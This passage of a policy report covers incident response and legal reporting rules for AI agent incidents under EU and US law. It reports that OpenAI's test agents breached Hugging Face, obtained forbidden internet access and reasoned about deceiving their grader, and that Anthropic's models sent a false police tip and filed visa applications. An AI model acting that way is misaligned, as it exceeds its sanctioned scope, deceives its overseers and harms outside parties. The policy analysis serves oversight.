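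Restarting an agent in stages limits the damage if the repair has failed. The refund company could first let the agent draft replies, then allow refunds of up to 20 euros, and restore the full 200-euro limit after a week without problems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admits that such documents cannot yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

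**Report.** The last three practices concern people and organisations outside the company. Laws set their own thresholds and deadlines for reporting, but an affected organisation may need help before any deadline passes.

### The affected organisation

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance's structure gives this criticism some support, because it addresses the developer at every stage and treats an organisation like Hugging Face mainly as a source of reports and a party to coordinate with. Practices for developers also cannot help a victim while the developer is unaware that its own agents are responsible. For several days in July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

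Companies that an agent could break into need their own response plans. After the breach, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, drew up a checklist for companies. One item is whether a company's response plan covers a vendor's internal test breaking into the company's systems. The plan should set out whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. Another item is whether the company could switch to an AI system under its own control if its usual provider refused to analyse suspicious files during an incident.

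The developer has the logs that would show what its agents took, while the victim may see only part of this. If an outside agent broke into the refund company's order system, the company would need the developer's logs to know which customers to warn. Voluntary guidance can encourage a developer to share its logs quickly, but it doesn't give the victim a right to demand them.

### Few published drills

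The ten practices build on SP 800-61, a general guide to handling security incidents that NIST revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) considers guides of this type inadequate for AI systems, because people may be unable to see why a system made a decision or to control its abnormal behaviour.

NIST collected similar concerns at a May 2026 workshop attended by more than 400 people. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented there, set out separate lines of work on attacks against AI systems and on misuse and malfunction. The resulting report, IR 8621, announced in November in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes gaps in organisations' preparation and response. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, improve monitoring and evidence collection, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. At the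 refund company, for example, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the company should stop the agent at three in the morning.

Few organisations have published tests of these responses. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that CISA's four-hour exercise in 2024 simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. A second exercise tested a draft guide for cooperation between companies and government, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a problem with a fictional AI system.

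In such exercises, people discuss what they would do. This can reveal that nobody knows who may halt an agent, but it does not measure how long the halt takes or whether the fallback works. CISA's exercises also concentrated on cybersecurity incidents, where the AI system is typically the target, rather than control incidents, where it is the source. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI continually uses its strongest models to test its containment, but this tests whether agents can escape, not how quickly staff react when they do.

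*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on US government agencies, argues that checklists and response plans need realistic exercises to expose their weaknesses. The refund company could run one in an afternoon on a copy of its systems with no real money. A tester would plant a fraudulent email without telling the staff on duty, then record when the monitor raises an alarm, when a staff member opens it, when that person stops the agent and when the last payment goes through. The test should continue until the agent is working normally again, because Knight's staff caused some of the damage while trying to repair the fault.

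A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a company can reliably stop an agent in time. If it succeeds in all ten of its drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The drills may also be easier than a real incident if they always take place on a quiet day. SANS asks whether a company has practised handling two or more serious incidents in the same week.

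## Legal duties to report incidents

A company that has stopped its agent may also have to report the incident to a public authority. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois now have their own laws. The refund company would rarely have to report an incident under the AI laws described here, because they focus on serious harm and mostly apply to the developers of the largest models. If its agent sent customers' addresses to strangers, the EU's older data-protection law would matter more, because it normally requires companies to report such a breach within 72 hours.

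### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the AI Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Recital 155, in the Act's preamble, gives the risks of systems that keep learning after release as one reason for this duty. That description would fit an agent that keeps notes on what has worked. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt a template for the plan, only three months before the first high-risk rules take effect.

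Article 73 requires the provider to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, or in some cases to the EU's AI Office. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
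- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that companies have widely criticised these terms as vague.

Suppose the mail-order company's agent also decides which customers may buy on credit, which would probably make it high-risk. The company would probably have to file a report if the agent refused nearly everyone from certain districts, but probably not if it wrongly refused one customer. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to significant interference on a large scale, and one of its examples is credit scoring that excludes people from certain places. A monitor that checks each decision separately could miss this pattern because each refusal might look reasonable, so the company would have to compare refusal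 rates between districts.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several EU countries. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate. If an investigative step would alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

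Breaking the reporting rules can cost a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

For now, Article 73 has little practical effect. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, the first of them to December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 by name, but they cannot apply until a system can legally count as high-risk. Even then, most systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent whose vendor regularly replaces the underlying model could lose that exemption quickly.

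### The most capable models

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The voluntary Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

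The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Later reports add the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. Developers must keep this documentation for at least five years. They also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users how to report an incident.

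According to the Code, a developer cannot reconstruct all of this afterwards, because records may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident, so developers should have a system for recording such information beforehand. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes a form for these reports that the Commission published in late 2025.

### State laws in the United States

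California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the group described in Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report one (Governor of California, 2025).

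Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Knight Capital's $460 million loss would not reach the $1 billion threshold. The fourth kind requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

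New York's AI safety law allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. The law also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Recipient | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authority, sometimes the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
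| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident in which their model was involved | Same as Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
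| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours |

SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the results to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. This gives the state some information about models that no customer can use yet. The public cannot request these assessments or the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law.

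The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. An EU fine of 3% of annual revenue could cost the same company $15 million, and the gap widens for larger companies.

### The White House demand

The federal government has told developers what it expects but has not yet written detailed rules. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage promptly. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

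The task force's statement is not a law, and when it appeared, developers had no settled definition of an incident or procedure for reporting one. The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA defines an incident, but it is voluntary and narrower than the task force's demand. It focuses on agents that break their operator's controls without being instructed to, while the task force also wants reports of hacks and jailbreaks. Developers may still comply with the demand to keep good relations with the government. It is unclear what penalty a developer would face for refusing.

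### Did the Hugging Face breach meet the thresholds?

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, according to Jonathan Snow, the official responsible at the Office of Emergency Services. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that he told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena considered the question less clear. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, and attacking a real company was arguably outside that design. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. OpenAI has since described the agents reasoning explicitly about deceiving the software that graded them, which makes this part of the definition easier to meet. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident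 must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Better hacking ability raises that risk somewhat, but Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI do too.

They also object that a developer often has to investigate an incident before it knows whether a model was deceptive or what the incident implies about catastrophic risk. If the definition makes the duty to report depend on the developer's conclusions, the state may never receive the information it needs to check them.

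OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code supports the first conclusion because it lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that developers must report within five days. OpenAI matched its evidence with Hugging Face's on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July.

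OpenAI could also argue that it had no duty to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity, and the Code states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording. The breach would therefore have to count as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations, perhaps because of the data the agents took. "Harm to property" does not obviously include copying data and code, even though that can be very damaging. Bastians and Herbosch have the stronger argument where a developer has signed the Code, as OpenAI has, because the Code's list would mean little if ordinary cyberattacks never qualified as serious incidents. A developer that has not signed could more easily dispute a duty to report.

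This breach involved a commercial model as well as unreleased ones. A breach carried out only by unreleased models would be harder to classify, because the Code covers a model's development as well as its release, but the Act was written mainly for products on the European market.

OpenAI's report about another incident raises similar doubts. OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German wiki with their own messages, and the Commission confirmed in September that the company had filed a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds the incident hard to fit into the Act's definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and there was no obvious serious harm to property. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the report arrived or which article it was filed under. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading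 of the law would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public promise to disclose more.

In both cases, OpenAI told EU authorities about events that it could plausibly have argued were below the threshold. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and a less well-known developer might have made that argument instead.

### Enforcement so far

Article 55 already applied during the breach, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler contrasts this with the very cooperative approach of the previous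 year.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, a company that builds a system on someone else's model can complain if it believes the model's developer has failed to report a serious incident. The refund company could use this channel if its vendor kept quiet about a fault, but it would first have to discover the fault, perhaps by comparing its records with those of the vendor's other customers.

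In November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reports the Commission already had were incomplete.

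The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. An open letter described by Uuk calls for "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Three months after the first requests, it is too early to tell whether the Commission is reluctant to use its stronger powers or is still collecting evidence.

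### Near misses and internal tests

The first two of GovAI's seven recommendations for changing the reporting rules would extend them to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for covering internal use is strong, because the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both happened during tests. Arnold and Llerena also argue that developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

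A rule requiring companies to report near misses might have helped before the breach. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents getting forbidden internet access, which plausibly counts as a near miss. To report it to a regulator, someone would have had to describe the problem in writing and explain what the company was doing about it. But the on-call staff who investigated the June alarm considered the activity part of the evaluation, so they would have seen nothing to report, even if the law required reports of near misses.

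The Code already gives near misses a limited role. Hennis counts three places where developers must consider them when assessing risks or updating their safety documents. The Code also requires the full report on a serious incident to include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. But developers do not have to report a near miss that is unconnected to a serious incident.

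The wording of any new reporting duty would affect how many reports officials have to read. The Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", which might cover every prompt injection that a filter blocks. OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding agents produced about 200 moderate alerts a month, many of them from deliberate tests. If every such alert counted as a near miss, 15 developers each sent 200 reports a month, and an official needed two hours to read each one, the reading would take 6,000 hours a month, or the full working time of about 38 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's entire AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

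Periodic summaries would avoid much of this work. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, and keeping fast deadlines for a small number of severe incidents. A quarterly summary could give the number of near misses of each kind and describe a few in detail. The regulator could also request the full records of some randomly chosen cases, so that companies could not present only favourable ones.

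### Investigations, attribution and records

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI voluntarily arranged outside reviews of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI argues that the limited scope of such investigations has left important questions unanswered. Arnold and Llerena list many questions about monitoring, such as how long detection took, whether the company's own monitors identified the problem, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Investigators in a mandatory inquiry could demand the records needed to answer them. The cost would be hard to justify for minor incidents, so the proposal needs a clear threshold for what is serious.

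Another recommendation is to make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible. A reporting duty on developers could not help the State Department or the Philadelphia police until Anthropic found its models' submissions. If each agent's requests had carried a reliable label, they could have contacted Anthropic months earlier. Labels would work less well for an agent that is trying to hide, or for an open model whose user can remove them.

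GovAI would also specify what data developers must keep. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after three months, it would probably have missed the first visa application, which went unnoticed for about four months. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would have been long enough in this case, but would be too short for a deviation that goes unnoticed for a year. Keeping every log for years costs money and creates privacy risks, because an agent's records can contain customers' letters and bank details. A compromise is to keep full records for a limited time and a shorter list of tool calls for longer.

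The remaining recommendations are to pilot legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and to require developers to fix the failures, prove they have done so and share the lessons. The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. After OpenAI's repairs in July, its agents were back on the internet within days, which shows why it is useful to check a fix.

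### Open models and smaller developers

Matias and Zhang, at the Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that rules based on computing power miss much of the danger. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The models adapted the worm's strategy to each new device. Matias and Zhang would base the rules instead on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting. They also want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open model cannot see what happens on other people's computers. If the refund company ran its agent on such a model, a law that applies only to the model's developer would never lead to a report about that agent.

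An advantage of using computing power as a criterion is that developers can calculate it before training starts. Autonomy has no agreed unit, and thousands of small companies would need legal advice on whether their agents exceeded the limit. But thresholds in computing power go out of date. The leaders of the Code's drafting group assumed that the EU's rules for the most capable models would cover about five to 15 providers, but warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon include hundreds of models, most of them far from the frontier. A fixed threshold can also miss a small model that controls dangerous tools.

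A reasonable compromise would leave the heaviest duties with large developers and ask other companies for a short report only when an agent causes serious harm. Matias and Zhang also call for common standards, since reports are hard to compare when they describe similar incidents differently. They add that models trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) have an incentive to mislead investigators. A report should therefore rely on logs and external records as well as the agent's own account.

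### The costs of being candid

A useful report describes what failed, when staff noticed and what they knew beforehand. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. If an honest report increases a company's chance of losing a lawsuit, its lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible.

The Code tries to reduce this problem by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. California exempts reports from public records requests, but the exemption does not by itself prevent a court from ordering the company to hand over the underlying documents. The legal protection that GovAI suggests could go further, but it would have to leave victims a way to claim compensation. Otherwise, companies could escape liability for careless work by reporting it quickly.

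Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may do with companies' assessments of internal use, even when a federal agency could make better use of them. Outsiders were able to contribute a lot to the public's understanding of the Hugging Face breach only because the two companies had published accounts of it. A regulator could publish a summary soon after receiving a report and hold back details that would help attackers.

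Several laws may each require a separate report on the same incident. If a bank's AI agent leaks customers' data, the bank might have to report it under data-protection, financial and AI rules, each with its own form and deadline. Article 73 of the EU AI Act limits this duplication for some high-risk systems. If their providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, they only have to report breaches of fundamental rights obligations under Article 73. A short first notice, followed by a full report once the incident is under control, would also let staff deal with the agent before writing the full report.

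### Deadlines and detection

Nearly all the deadlines in the table start when somebody becomes aware of an incident, so they do not limit how long it can go unnoticed. A company that monitors its agents poorly can meet every deadline because it rarely learns of anything it has to report. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the police, and told the police about a week later, in early October. The tip probably met none of the legal thresholds, but even if New York's 72-hour rule had applied, it could have shortened only the week between finding the tip and telling the police.

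Counts of reports, like counts of published incidents, depend on how well a developer detects incidents as well as how many it has. If two developers each have 20 reportable incidents in a year, one that detects 90% of them files 18 reports, while one that detects 25% files five and looks safer. If regulators or journalists punish companies for filing many reports, they will discourage the searches of old logs that uncovered most of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

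A written duty to monitor does not solve this either. Article 72 will require providers to collect data systematically, but a provider with an excellent plan could still have a monitor that misses most deviations. The open letter to EU leaders makes a similar complaint about the rules for the most capable models, which depend heavily on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

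The July 2026 amendments give the AI Office some of the powers this would require, at least for the AI systems it supervises directly. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system, order the company to keep its data and appoint outside auditors. A company that does not cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. An auditor could test the company's monitor by planting deviations and checking random samples of unflagged sessions.
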